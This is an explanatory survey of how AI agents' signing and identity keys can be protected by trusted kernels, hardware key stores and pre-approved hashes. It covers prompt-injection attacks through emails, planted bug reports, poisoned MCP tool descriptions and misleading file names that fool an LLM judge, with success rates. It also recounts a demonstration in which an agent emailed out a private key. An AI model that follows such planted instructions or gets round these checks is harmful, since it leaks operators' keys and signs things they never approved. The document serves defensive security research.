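An attacker who controls the kernel can make statements in the name of any program on the machine. Sirer and colleagues accept that an operating system's statements are trustworthy only if the system is free of bugs, so they kept the trusted part of Nexus small, at 20,490 lines of code. A single Broadcom network driver has 16,920 lines, but Nexus runs its drivers outside the kernel and restricts what they can do. The 20,490 lines exclude the standard guard because applications can supply their own, but anyone who uses the standard one must also trust its 4,157 lines. The TPM does not protect against kernel bugs, because its registers stay the same when an attacker exploits one in the running kernel.

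Even a correct kernel may have very little information about the programs it names. It identifies a program by the hash of its file, but Sirer and colleagues point out that a hash taken at launch does not adequately describe a program whose behaviour depends on its inputs. AI agents are an extreme case. The orchestrator has the same hash before and after it reads the planted bug report, even if the hash includes the model's weights.

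Nexus has two ways to establish what a program can do, beyond identifying it by its hash. First, an analysis program can examine the connections between processes and certify, for example, that a video player has no route to the disk or the network. A film company could then let viewers use any player that passes, instead of insisting on a short list of players approved by hash. Second, a monitor placed between the program and the rest of the system can inspect, change or block each message.

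For an agent, the monitor seems more useful than the analysis, because nobody can reliably predict from a model's weights what it will request. Analyzing which services the agent can reach would still help. With either method, the recipient will often still need a hash to check that the analysis program or the monitor is genuine. But a hash is much more informative for these programs, because they are small and have fixed jobs.

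Updates also cause difficulty, because even a one-line fix changes a program's hash. Taos's access rules therefore refer to a program by name. The certification authority lets a chosen person sign certificates that link new hashes to that name, so the person can release a new version without anyone editing the rules. But anyone who steals that person's key can give malware the program's name and all its permissions. An old version with a known flaw also keeps the name until its certificate expires.

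Nexus is stricter about its own kernel. A modified kernel cannot use the Nexus key or decrypt the data that the original saved. This stops an attacker who replaces the kernel and restarts the machine, but it would also lock out a legitimate security update unless the old kernel first transferred its keys and data to the new one.

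## AgentKernel: a kernel that holds each agent's identity key

To use Nexus, a company would have to replace the operating system on its computers. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues at Tsinghua University, 2026) instead proposes a trusted kernel for AI agents that works alongside an ordinary operating system. Each agent has its own key pair, but the kernel keeps the private key, so an agent must request a signature from the kernel to prove its identity.

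The design relies on two trusted services. The Agent Kernel runs on the agent's machine and holds the keys. The Global Agent Registry runs elsewhere and does the job of the certification authority in the Taos example, signing an identity card for each agent. Every kernel trusts the registry's signature, so anyone who stole the registry's key could forge a card for any agent. The section on SAGA discusses this danger. AgentKernel also filters what agents read, labels what they remember and restricts what their tools can do, but this section covers those parts only where they affect the keys.

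The group had already designed a version for phones, called Aura. *Blind Gods and Broken Screens* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Aura against a commercial phone assistant. Most of the detail about keys and messages comes from *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which describes a companion protocol for agents on different machines. The group dropped an earlier blockchain protocol because of the delays and fees, and because all participants had to share one ledger.

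### Creating the key and the card

Suppose a company installs the deployment agent from the running example. The steps are roughly these:

1. The employee installing the agent, whom the design calls the operator, logs in through a service such as Google or GitHub and tells the kernel the agent's name and the permissions it needs.
2. The kernel generates a new Ed25519 key pair. Ed25519 is a signature scheme that does the same job as RSA with much shorter keys.
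3. The kernel drafts an identity card containing the public key and sends it to the registry.
4. The registry checks the draft and signs it.
5. The kernel stores the signed card and gives the agent only a handle to the key, as an HSM does for software on its host.

The signed card has the form

`card = Sign_registry(agent identifier ‖ public key ‖ S_max)`

where `‖` means "joined to" and `S_max` is the agent's ceiling, the largest set of permissions it may ever use. The card ties the key to four facts about the agent, each under a different party's control.

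| Fact | Who controls it | What the registry does |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The developer, who signs the agent when building it | Checks that the developer has enrolled |
| Code | The system that builds the agent | Checks the hash of the code |
| Operator | The person installing the agent | Checks the login |
| Deployment | Whoever runs the platform | Records the customer, environment and region |

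Zou and colleagues argue that an attacker who takes over the operator's account still cannot substitute different code or pose as a different developer, because each fact has an independent signature. This claim seems too strong, because the formula contains only one signature, the registry's, and the registry merely records the deployment details. Another agent's kernel that receives the card has to rely on the registry having done its checks properly.

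The registry also checks the code only when it issues the card, not each time the agent starts. Aura ties its kernel more closely to the hardware. The kernel is a module protected by the phone's TEE, and each stage of startup verifies the next, beginning with code fixed in the chip. If the kernel's hash or configuration is wrong, the kernel does not load and no agent can run. The TEE can also attest to a remote party that the genuine kernel is running.

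AgentKernel leaves this link to future work. Without it, a company that receives a valid card from another company cannot tell whether a genuine kernel holds the matching key or someone keeps it in a text file.

The kernel must also identify which agent is using a handle. Aura's kernel reads the caller's process number, user ID and security label from the operating system and compares them with the identity tied to the handle, much as Taos tagged each request with the calling process. This suits Android, which normally gives every app its own user ID. On a server, though, ten agents may share one account, so AgentKernel gives each running task its own token and ties that token to a separate group of processes.

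### How two kernels check each other

The orchestrator now wants to give the deployment agent a job, and the two run on different machines. Zou and colleagues describe the following exchange:

1. The orchestrator's kernel looks up both agents' cards. It checks the registry's signatures and expiry dates, and confirms that neither card is on the registry's revocation list.
2. It generates a nonce, a random number for one use only. The nonce is 32 bytes long and valid for 60 seconds. The kernel signs it with the orchestrator's key and sends the nonce and signature to the other kernel.
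3. The deployment agent's kernel checks the signature against the public key on the orchestrator's card. It then generates a nonce of its own, signs it with the deployment agent's key and sends both back.
4. The orchestrator's kernel checks that signature in the same way.
5. The kernels work out which permissions the session should have. Each issues a session token containing those permissions, an expiry time and a shared secret, which is a hash of the two nonces and the two signatures.

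The group calls this "mutual attestation", but it shows only that each side controls a key. Hardware attestation would also show what software is running.

As written, the exchange could let a malicious kernel impersonate another agent. In a standard version, each side signs a number that the other side chose, which proves that the signature is new. Here each kernel signs its own number, and the signed message includes neither the time nor the intended recipient. Suppose the deployment agent belongs to another company with a malicious kernel. That kernel could pass as the orchestrator by forwarding the orchestrator's number and signature to a third kernel, which couldn't tell that they came from a different conversation.

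The shared secret would not prevent this, because it is a hash of values that the two sides have just sent each other. Encrypting the connection would keep out eavesdroppers but not this attacker, who is at one end of it. Storing the orchestrator's key in hardware would not help either, because the attack doesn't need that key.

The standard remedy is for each kernel to sign the other's nonce together with both agents' names, and for the two sides to derive the secret through a key exchange that never transmits it. The published steps may be a simplified account of a sounder protocol. The group has not yet formally verified the protocol, though formal verification is good at finding this kind of mistake.

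A session token expires after a set time, or earlier if either agent stops running. In Aura, the kernel also records which process received each token and rejects the token if any other process presents it, so another program on the phone cannot use a token copied from a log file. This protection is weaker between machines, because the receiving kernel cannot identify which process on the other machine is using the token and has to rely on the kernel there.

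When both agents run on one machine, a single kernel holds both keys and the whole exchange takes place inside it. Signatures then add little, for the reason Sirer and colleagues gave about Nexus.

### Working out the permissions

Zou and colleagues combine permissions from different sources by intersection, which means that an agent may do something only if every source allows it:

`S_eff = S_dev ∩ S_ops ∩ S_ctx`

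Here `S_dev` is what the developer declared the agent might need, `S_ops` is what the operator granted, and `S_ctx` is what the kernel allows in the current circumstances. For the deployment agent, the sets might be:

- `S_dev` = {read code, run tests, install on test, install on production}
- `S_ops` = {read code, install on test, install on production}
- `S_ctx` = {read code, run tests, install on test}, because it is the weekend and the company allows production releases only on weekdays

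The result is `S_eff` = {read code, install on test}. The agent cannot run tests, because the operator did not grant that permission, and it cannot install on production until Monday.

The group argues that a mistake in one policy can therefore deny legitimate access but never grant unauthorized access. This holds only if another set omits the permission. If the operator had meant to exclude production but forgot, the card would still allow it because the developer had declared it. Developers who sell one agent to many customers have good reason to declare broad permissions, so the operator's set will often be the one that limits access.

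A session between two agents has a second rule:

`S_session = S_policy ∩ S_max(A) ∩ S_max(B)`

`A` is the agent making the request, `B` is the agent receiving it, and `S_policy` is what B's own rules allow A to ask for. Suppose the cards and rules are:

- `S_max(orchestrator)` = {read code, install on test, send email}
- `S_max(deployment agent)` = {read code, install on test, install on production}
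- `S_policy` = {install on test, install on production}

The session permits only {install on test}. The deployment agent has permission to install on production and would do so for the orchestrator, but the orchestrator's ceiling excludes production installs. This is a good defence against the confused deputy problem, because an agent with few permissions cannot use those of a more powerful one.

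But it also makes dividing up the work harder. An orchestrator that never installs anything itself still needs "install on test" on its card to ask another agent to do so. An orchestrator that manages ten specialists needs every permission it will ask them to use, which makes it the most valuable agent to attack.

AgentKernel also applies intersection to skills, which are add-on packages that give an agent new abilities. When a workflow combines several skills, the kernel keeps only the permissions they all share. Taken literally, this would make many workflows impossible. If one skill may only read files and another may only send messages, they share no permissions, so an agent that needs both to send a report could do neither. The designers presumably mean to check each skill separately against the agent's ceiling, but that different rule would let an agent leak a file by reading it with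 one skill and sending it with the other.

### Sub-agents and revocation

Agents often start other agents to handle part of a task. In AgentKernel, an agent must request an identity for a sub-agent from the kernel, as a program requests a new process from the operating system.

Suppose the deployment agent wants a sub-agent to install and clean up test versions, and requests {install on test, delete backups}. The kernel follows the chain of cards from the deployment agent up to the registry and then compares the request with the deployment agent's ceiling. The ceiling does not include "delete backups", so the kernel refuses the request. If the deployment agent requested only {install on test}, the kernel would approve the request, generate a new key pair for the sub-agent and obtain a card for it from the registry.

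The comparison uses the ceiling on the parent's card, not what the parent may do at the time. A sub-agent created on Saturday could therefore have "install on production" on its card, and the kernel would need to apply the weekend restriction to the sub-agent separately.

The sub-agent's card cannot outlast its parent's. It also names the same customer and environment, so an agent working for one customer cannot create a sub-agent that works for another. The kernel limits the number of generations as well:

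`depth limit = min(kernel's limit, requested limit)`

If the kernel's limit is 3 and an agent requests 5, the limit is 3. If the agent requests 1, the limit is 1.

In InterSAGE, the parent's key signs the sub-agent's card. The deployment agent's identity key is therefore also an issuing key, like the orchestrator's in the original example. Someone who stole it could sign cards for new sub-agents, unless the registry refused to issue them.

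A sub-agent's card is valid only if every card above it is valid, so revoking one card also invalidates every card below it. If the company discovers that the deployment agent has been acting on a planted bug report, it can revoke that agent's card and stop all its sub-agents at once, without having to find them first. This matters because an attacker who controls an agent may have created sub-agents specifically to keep operating after that agent is removed.

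The group describes this as instant, but it takes effect on other kernels only when word of the revocation reaches them. The group suggests that kernels keep copies of cards, so that they don't have to contact the registry every time, and that the registry send out revocation notices. A kernel that misses a notice would keep accepting the revoked card and those below it.

Subtree revocation also complicates routine key replacement. To replace an agent's key, the kernel generates a new key pair, revokes the old card and obtains a new one with the same four facts. If revocation always invalidates the subtree, replacing the orchestrator's key would disable every agent below it until each got a new card.

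### Whether a compromised agent can forge signatures

Zou and colleagues claim that "a compromised agent cannot forge attestations or escalate its own token scope". They compare the agent to an ordinary program, which cannot forge what the operating system's kernel issues. Whether the claim holds depends on how much the attacker controls and where the kernel stores the key. InterSAGE offers three options for where to store it.

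The simplest place to keep the key is a file that only one user account can read, which the group recommends for development and testing. For ordinary production use, the kernel can keep it in the operating system's built-in store for passwords and keys, such as Keychain on a Mac or DPAPI on Windows. For high-security uses, the kernel can keep the key in a TEE, which also does the signing.

| Attacker has | Key in a file | Key in the system keychain | Key in a TEE |
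|---|---|---|---|
| Injected text | Safe if the agent's tools cannot open the file | Safe if the agent's tools cannot query the keychain | Safe |
| The agent's process | Exposed if agent and kernel share a user account | Often exposed if they share a user account | Safe |
| The host operating system | Exposed | Usually exposed | Safe from copying, but not from misuse |
| Physical access | Usually exposed | Depends on the machine | Depends on the processor |

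The claim is convincing against injected text. The agent has only a handle, so no instruction can make it reveal the key, provided its tools cannot read the key either. On Linux, AgentKernel helps keep tools from reading the key by using eBPF, a feature that runs small checking programs inside the operating system. Before a tool starts, a guardian program lists the files and network addresses the tool may use, and eBPF applies that list to the tool and every process it starts. Injected text can still lead the agent to misuse permissions it legitimately has. The group treats this as a failure of the model and outside the protocol's scope.

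The claim is much harder to defend when an attacker controls the agent's process. Restricting a file to one account doesn't protect it from an agent running under that account. DPAPI has a similar weakness, since by default it decrypts a secret for any program the same user runs. The kernel needs at least its own process and its own account.

AgentKernel's designers say that a company can deploy it either as a separate process beside the agent or as a library embedded in the agent's software. If the embedded version keeps the key in the agent's own memory, an attacker who controls the agent's process can read it. The designers make the same criticism of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, whose policy engine shares a process with the agent it governs. They argue that the form of deployment is secondary as long as the agent cannot bypass the kernel, but an agent that shares memory with the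 kernel has an obvious way to bypass it.

AgentKernel's threat model excludes an attacker who controls the operating system. A TEE would keep such an attacker from copying the key, but probably not from misusing it. The kernel relies on the operating system to identify the caller, so the attacker could make any program look like the orchestrator and obtain genuine signatures in its name. If only the key is in the TEE and the rest of the kernel is outside, the attacker could also skip the permission checks. The threat model also excludes side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from timing or power use, and physical attacks. A later section describes physical attacks that have extracted keys from TEEs.

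The kernel also signs a log of the agent's actions. Each entry includes a hash of the previous one, so an attacker who takes over the agent cannot secretly rewrite what it did earlier. But the kernel keeps signing entries after the takeover, and it records the attacker's actions as the agent's.

### What else the design has to trust

Keeping the identity key in the kernel achieves little if the agent can do its work without the key. Suppose someone left a password for the production machine in the deployment agent's configuration file. An attacker who controls the agent could log in with that password and install hotfix 4.3 without sending the kernel a request it could refuse.

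AgentKernel therefore requires that agents reach language models, tools and stored data only through three connectors that the kernel controls. An agent must have no leftover passwords, direct connections to tools or other routes to its files. Zou and colleagues say that their entire security argument depends on this condition, and that whoever deploys the system is responsible for meeting it. They suggest software to search for open files and network connections that bypass the connectors, but have not built it. In a company that already runs many agents, finding every old credential may be harder than installing the kernel.

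The group also acknowledges that the trusted part of the system is large. It includes the registry, the Agent Kernel, the three connectors, the operating system's eBPF machinery and two language models. One model screens text before the agent reads it, and the other judges whether doubtful actions match what the user wanted. An attacker may be able to fool these models with text, just as they can fool the agent.

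The key's secrecy depends on AgentKernel's code, the key store and, except with a TEE, the operating system, but not on the language models. A compromised Linux kernel would expose most keys, and Linux is vastly larger than the trusted part of Nexus. A company that wanted only the identity system could leave out the language models and have much less to trust, but it would lose their protection against misuse.

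### What the group has measured

The AgentKernel paper reports no measurements of speed or security. It lists several things that still need testing, including how long it takes to install the eBPF restrictions each time a tool runs and how well the whole system resists a determined attacker. It gives short arguments for its security properties and leaves formal proofs for later. The InterSAGE paper also defers its detailed proofs and benchmarks to other papers. Its security analysis says "we prove", but gives only an informal argument.

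Aura is the only one of the three designs with experimental results. Zou and colleagues used the MobileSafetyBench tests to compare it with Doubao Mobile Assistant, a commercial assistant that operates a phone by looking at the screen. Aura completed 94.3% of low-risk tasks, compared with roughly 75% for Doubao. On high-risk tasks, attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time against Aura. Doubao's figure is about 40% in the paper's abstract but over 50% in its introduction.

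This is a large improvement on either figure, but we can learn little from it about key storage. Aura replaces screen-reading with structured messages between apps, filters incoming text, tracks untrusted data and checks risky actions. Any of these could account for most of the difference. To test the identity system, researchers would need to give an attacker control of an agent and see whether the attacker could steal its key or pass as another agent.

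### AgenticOS puts its kernel below the operating system

In *AgenticOS*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a group mostly at the Chinese technology company Tencent, put the trusted kernel in a more protected place. Their "Ghost Kernel" runs at the machine's highest privilege level, either in the layer that controls virtual machines or in a TEE. They assume that an attacker can run any code inside the agent's compartment. The agent cannot call the Ghost Kernel at all, which removes the usual way of attacking a kernel from a program.

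The Ghost Kernel only allocates isolated memory, shares out processor time and measures software for attestation. Its designers hope to keep it small enough for formal verification, whereas AgentKernel's security depends on a full operating system underneath it.

A separate gateway, not the Ghost Kernel, stores the agents' private keys, passwords and access tokens. The gateway also handles all communication with the outside world, so it contains complicated code for protocols such as SSH and HTTP. A bug in that code could expose the keys even if the Ghost Kernel has no flaws. Another component checks each request against the agent's declared task and issues or revokes the agent's permissions.

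AgenticOS also requires more work from the people who build agents. An agent declares in advance what it needs, and the system creates only the matching functions. The agent cannot start arbitrary programs or open its own network connections, so developers would have to rewrite much existing agent software. AgentKernel is designed to fit beneath the frameworks developers already use, but as a result its keys are usually only as safe as the operating system it runs on.

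## An experiment with a hardware key store that an agent can call

In August 2026, Sambrook and Sovio of Huawei's hardware security laboratory in Helsinki published a test of whether an attacker could steal or misuse signing keys. They built a key store that an agent can call as a tool, planted malicious instructions in the text the agent read, and counted how often the agent signed the wrong file or gave away a key. The AgentKernel group did not run this kind of test on its own keys.

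Hiding the key stopped attackers from stealing it, but when the agent could request signatures freely, 18 of 108 attacks still produced a signature the user had not asked for. With all the design's checks switched on, no attack succeeded. Most of that protection comes from a simple comparison, which works only if somebody knows in advance exactly what the agent should sign.

### What happened to OpenClaw's keys

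Sambrook and Sovio's account of the five-minute email attack on OpenClaw seems to merge separate events from early 2026.

The five-minute figure comes from a demonstration. On 27 January Matvey Kukuy, the chief executive of Archestra AI, which builds security software for agents, emailed malicious instructions to an agent running OpenClaw (then called Clawdbot). Kukuy asked the agent to check its mail and received a private key. ForkLog's *Critical Vulnerabilities Found in Clawdbot AI Agent for Cryptocurrency Theft* (2026) identifies it as an OpenSSH key, which people use to log in to other machines and can also use to sign code. Kaspersky's *Don’t get pinched* (2026) describes the same demonstration. Neither account mentions an outside victim.

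Sambrook and Sovio cite a news story about a real theft of a signing key, but that theft didn't depend on an email or on fooling a language model. The Hacker News (2026) reported that ordinary malware had copied one user's OpenClaw files, including one that contained the private key the user's device used to sign messages within OpenClaw. Hudson Rock, the security company that found the infection, says the malware searched for sensitive file types and folder names and had no special component for OpenClaw.

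The paper also mentions a software flaw, CVE-2026-25253. According to the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) entry *CVE-2026-25253 Detail* (2026), older versions of OpenClaw took a server address from a web link and sent that server a token without asking the user. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) rates the flaw's severity 8.8 out of 10 because the recipient could use the token to change the victim's settings and run commands. MITRE (2026), a US research organisation, investigated four OpenClaw attacks, including this flaw but not Kukuy's email.

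A hardware key store would have stopped Kukuy's attack as it was carried out, because the agent would have found no key file to send. The malware could not have copied the device key either, though it might have requested signatures while it was running. Hardware would not have helped with the token flaw, because the attacker needed only the token, not a private key.

### The confused deputy

Even when the key is in a chip, an attacker can email the agent a request to sign a file, and the chip cannot detect that the operator never wanted the signature. Companies have long kept keys in hardware, but Sambrook notes in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing*, a poster from May 2026, that traditional key stores served deterministic applications, not models interpreting open-ended tasks.

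The problem is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident that happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. The billing file was in the same directory. One customer named the billing file as the place for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

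The compiler had two sources of authority, the customer who ran it and its own permission to write in the system directory. It could not specify to the operating system which authority to use for each file. Checking file names would not have solved this, because customers had good reasons to name files in other directories, and the billing file was not the only sensitive one. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

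Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. Customers would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer who wasn't allowed to change the billing file wouldn't have a capability for it.

An agent with access to a key store is in much the same position as the compiler. Its authority to sign comes from the operator, but the name of the file may come from a stranger's email. Tymshare's programmers could write code that kept the statistics file and the output file apart, and lacked only a way to express the difference to the operating system. The agent's case is harder in this respect because a language model reads both the operator's request and the stranger's email as text and may follow either. Something outside the model therefore has to record what the operator wanted, preferably before the model reads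 the email.

### Two commits and five layers

Sambrook and Sovio explain their design with two jobs for a coding agent, each ending in a signed commit, a recorded set of changes to a program's code. In the first, the operator has already reviewed an exact patch, and the agent only has to apply and commit it. In the second, the agent has to find a bug, write a fix and commit it.

The agent reaches the key store through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to tools. MCP does not itself check who may call which tool, so a trusted kernel between the agent and the key store does that. A signature requires five layers:

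1. The operator registers the agent and the key store, along with a ceiling on the agent's permissions. Unregistered programs cannot open a session.
2. The kernel opens a short session for each conversation, using a protocol adapted from SAGA, the subject of the next section. Before the agent reads any outside text, the session fixes the user's exact words, an expiry time and a maximum number of signatures.
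3. Fixed rules check each request against the agent's permissions, the signature limit and any content the operator has approved in advance. They also check whether the agent has read material from the web.
4. A second language model, the judge, compares the request with the user's words. Some requests then go to a human.
5. The key store makes the signature and returns it without releasing the key.

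For the reviewed patch, the operator computes a hash before the agent starts work:

`C = SHA-256(approved content)`

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and nobody knows a practical way to find different content with the same hash. The kernel stores `C`. When the agent later requests a signature, the kernel goes ahead only if

`SHA-256(content to be signed) = C`

If a malicious instruction in the project's README file leads the agent to add one line to the patch, the hashes differ and the kernel rejects the request in under a millisecond. It doesn't matter how the attacker persuaded the agent. The kernel stores only one approved hash at a time, because with a list, an attacker could use an old approval to get the wrong document signed later in the session.

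This check would be useless if the agent could approve a hash itself. The kernel offers the agent tools to list keys, read files, fetch web pages and request signatures. Only the operator's software gets the tools that store a hash, set the user's request or approve a waiting signature. Leaving a tool off the agent's list stops the model from choosing it, but an attacker who controls the agent's process could still try to call the tool by name, so the kernel also has to check who is calling.

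The prototype needs more work to handle real commits. A commit in Git, the standard system for tracking code changes, includes a timestamp and a reference to the previous commit, which may not exist yet when the operator approves the patch. The prototype therefore signs only the state of the files and the commit message, and Git cannot verify that signature in its usual format.

When the agent writes its own fix, the operator has no content to hash. The judge checks the request first and can block it. Any request the judge lets through goes to a human, because the kernel has no approved hash to compare it with. If nobody answers in time, the kernel refuses the request.

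The kernel also marks a session as tainted whenever the agent fetches a web page, and the agent cannot remove the mark. After that, every signature needs human approval, even one for the reviewed patch. Reading a local file does not taint the session, on the grounds that the operator controls the directory. This seems optimistic for a code project, where many files may come from outside contributors. The agent could also pass off web text as local by saving it to a file and reading it back. Sambrook and Sovio prevent this by giving the agent no tool for writing files through the kernel, but a coding agent needs some way to write files.

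### How the kernel uses the key

The kernel communicates with the key store through PKCS#11, a standard programming interface that HSMs, smart cards and TPMs support. A program opens a session with the device and receives a handle for each key it may use. The handle is valid only within that session. To sign, the program passes the handle and the data to `C_Sign`, which returns a signature.

In this design, even the handle stays inside the kernel. The agent receives only a random identifier, which the kernel looks up in an encrypted table. An attacker who broke into the table could try to redirect a request to the wrong key but could not extract any key from it.

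Because the interface is standard, switching hardware mostly means changing a library path. Sambrook and Sovio ran the same software on SoftHSMv2, a program that imitates an HSM, and on a physical TPM made by Infineon. Their integration tests passed on both, but they ran the attack trials only on the emulator.

### Planting instructions in the agent's documents

For the main experiment, Sambrook and Sovio took an attack template from AgentDojo, a public set of tests for prompt injection. The template is a message written to look as if it came from the user, with an instruction to do something else before the real task. They combined three ordinary tasks, all involving signing a contract, with four attacker goals. Two goals were to get a different file signed, one was to get an extra file signed before the real task, and one was to make the agent read out a private key.

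That gives 12 scenarios. Each scenario ran four times on each of three models, both with and without the protection, for 144 trials per condition. The system prompt instructed the models to follow all instructions, so that their own caution would not hide the effect of the design. In every protected trial, the operator's software had approved the correct contract's hash in advance.

The table shows how many attacks succeeded.

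| Attacker's goal | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen2.5-72B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | All three, unprotected | All three, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get a different file signed | 4 of 24 | 11 of 24 | 1 of 24 | 16 of 72 | 0 of 72 |
| Get an extra file signed first | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 2 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Obtain the private key | 2 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 8 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Total | 7 of 48 | 11 of 48 | 8 of 48 | 26 of 144 | 0 of 144 |

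The overall success rate fell from 18.1% to 0%, and the 95% confidence interval for the protected rate extends to 2.6%. The 18.1% combines two baselines. In the key-theft trials, the unprotected agent could access an ordinary folder containing a key file. In the trials with other goals, it already used the emulated key store, with the kernel's checks turned off. Hiding the key was the only protection in those trials, and 18 of 108 attacks (16.7%) succeeded.

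The result for key theft was almost certain from the start, because the protected agent had no key file to find. The other zeros were also predictable, because if the code is correct, a different file cannot pass the hash check in any trial. The experiment is mainly useful as a test of whether the software works as intended.

The 2.6% bound also depends on the trials being independent. The researchers set the models to give their most likely answer each time, so the four runs of each scenario were probably nearly identical. The experiments cost $3.79 in total in model fees, so the researchers could have afforded many more scenarios.

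The 18.1% figure also doesn't predict how often a company's own agent would fall for an attack. Sambrook and Sovio left out a fourth model, Minimax-M27, because it followed the planted instructions only once in 48 trials. The rate for gpt-oss-120b also differed between hosting services, at 21.7% in an earlier run and 14.6% in the published one.

Other models have resisted attacks much better. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* cites a 2026 contest with 272,000 attacks, in which success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contest counted an attack as successful only if the agent also hid the harmful action from the user. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) describes a challenge to extract a secret by email from an OpenClaw agent running Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody succeeded in 6,000 attempts.

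But OpenClaw also notes that attackers who adapt to a defence have beaten leading defences more than 80% of the time. The hash check has the advantage that its result doesn't depend on the model.

### Ordinary work and attacks on the session

A key store that refused every request would also score zero on the attack tests, so Sambrook and Sovio tested four harmless signing tasks. The agents completed the task in all 20 runs in which they attempted it. Only 10 of those runs had the protection switched on, so the true success rate with protection could be as low as about 72%. In another four runs, gpt-oss-120b never tried to sign anything, with or without the protection.

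The researchers also attacked the session directly, without a language model. They replayed an old handshake, changed one byte of a session token, tried to overwrite the user's request, and asked for more signatures than the session allowed. They tried each attack 20 times, and all 80 attempts failed. The checks are fixed rules, so repeating an attack adds little evidence. The results suggest that the protocol avoids these four mistakes, but the tests would not detect a flaw elsewhere in it.

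### Poisoned tool descriptions

Attackers can also put instructions in a tool's description. An agent using MCP reads these descriptions to learn what each tool does, so whoever controls one tool server can try to influence how the agent uses the others.

Sambrook and Sovio took examples from MCPTox, a collection of such attacks. The original attacks, which misuse general tools for files, web pages and email, succeeded in 37% to 48% of trials, depending on the model. When the researchers rewrote them for signing tools, the rates fell to 3% to 9%. They then wrote three attacks to redirect a signature. These worked in 9 of 9 trials on gpt-oss-120b and 8 of 9 on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but never on Qwen2.5-72B. With an approved hash, neither the rewritten attacks nor the new ones succeeded.

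We should expect this, because the kernel compares the content to be signed regardless of where the agent's instructions came from. However, when the researchers compare their defence with others, they set its 0% against a baseline range of 36.7% to 100%. The lower part of that range comes from the original MCPTox attacks, which they did not test their defence on. A kernel that guards only signatures would not stop a poisoned description from making the agent misuse its email.

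They also tried the new attacks on jobs with no approved hash, such as asking the agent to process an inbox and sign whatever needs signing. Without protection, 56 of 60 attacks succeeded. With protection, none succeeded, because the kernel sent the requests for human approval and nobody answered. The judge didn't stop any of the attacks, since it approved all 264 signing requests it received.

### A plausible file name fools the judge

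The judge is a small language model that runs locally. It receives the user's original words, the tool's name, the key's identifier, the file's name and size, part of the file's hash, and whether the session is tainted. It does not receive the document itself, so instructions planted there cannot reach it, but an attacker may still influence the file name.

To test the judge alone, Sambrook and Sovio turned off the hash check and human approval. The first two rows of this table combine results for gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, while the last row covers only gpt-oss-120b.

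| What the user asked for | File the attacker wanted signed | Successful attacks without the judge | Successful attacks with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign `contract.txt` | `appendix_b.txt` | 54 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Sign `contract.txt` | `contract_v2_final_approved.txt` | 45 of 60 | 44 of 60 |
| Sign something, with no file named | `appendix_b.txt` | 19 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

The judge blocked no requests for `contract_v2_final_approved.txt`, so the 16 attacks that failed in that test must have failed for another reason, such as the agent not following the planted instructions. The judge stopped every attempt to sign `budget_leak.txt`, but it had been instructed to reject names containing words like "leak".

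Most of the judge's successes came from detecting that two file names were unrelated, and an attacker can easily choose a better name. A judge that could read the documents might do better, but the documents could contain instructions aimed at it. Sambrook and Sovio accept that none of their guarantees depends on the judge and that a company could remove it. They keep it because it can reject clumsy attacks without bothering a person.

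### Approving an action before the agent reads anything

The hash check is the best part of the design, but it covers a narrow set of jobs. An operator who can compute the hash of a file could usually sign the file directly. Involving the agent makes sense if the signature should wait until the agent has done something else, such as applying the patch and running tests. Even then, the kernel checks only the content, so it would still sign if the agent had skipped the tests.

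Sambrook and Sovio illustrate the idea's wider use with an agent that pays invoices. The operator could fix the amount and the recipient before the agent opens the invoice, and the kernel would then compare the payment with those values. The operator has to make this decision before an attacker's text can affect it. The payment mandates described in a later section use the user's own signature for a similar purpose.

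SC Media recommends that companies check every tool that writes data for the same weakness. Each tool should verify that the user requested the action, not just that the agent has permission to call the tool.

This approach could also work for the orchestrator's authorization tokens. The operator could record "install billing 4.2 on test" and let the kernel build the token from that. The operator could not hash the token itself in advance, because it contains the time of issue and a unique identifier. A planted bug report could still lead the orchestrator to request hotfix 4.3, but the kernel would reject the request. The recorded instruction would work rather like one of Hardy's capabilities, since it identifies one action and permits it.

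Such a system is useful only as far as the operator can say what should happen. If the job is "fix whatever is broken", the operator cannot give a precise instruction, and a vague one such as "install any hotfix" would let the attack through.

### Delays and throughput

The physical TPM is far slower than the emulator. Sambrook and Sovio report these approximate times for a single request to a warmed-up system, not counting the time the agent's own model takes.

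| | Emulator | Physical TPM |
|---|---|---|
| Signature alone | 1 ms | 341 ms |
| Whole request without the judge | 10 ms | 350 ms |
| Whole request with the judge | 1,069 ms | 1,409 ms |

A delay of about a second hardly matters for a software release, but it is more serious when many agents share one key store. The next table shows the results without the judge. Its delays start higher than those above, probably because they include the time taken to open a session with the key store.

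| Agents signing at once | Emulator: average delay | Emulator: requests per second | TPM: average delay | TPM: requests per second | TPM: failed requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 ms | 3.7 | 1.3 s | 0.44 | 0 of 5 |
| 5 | 61 ms | 13.5 | 6.0 s | 0.47 | 0 of 25 |
| 10 | 77 ms | 19.5 | 10.9 s | 0.20 | 1 of 50 |
| 20 | 169 ms | 19.5 | 31.1 s | 0.27 | 67 of 100 |

With 20 agents, two-thirds of the TPM requests failed. The chip was so slow that the 300-second sessions expired before the agents had finished. Longer sessions would help but would also give an attacker more time to misuse them. A dedicated HSM would presumably perform much better, but the experiment did not include one.

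The judge is also a bottleneck. On the emulator, it limited the whole system to about 0.8 requests per second because a single graphics card handled one request at a time. With 20 agents, the average delay was 23.6 seconds. The researchers did not test the judge and the TPM together under load.

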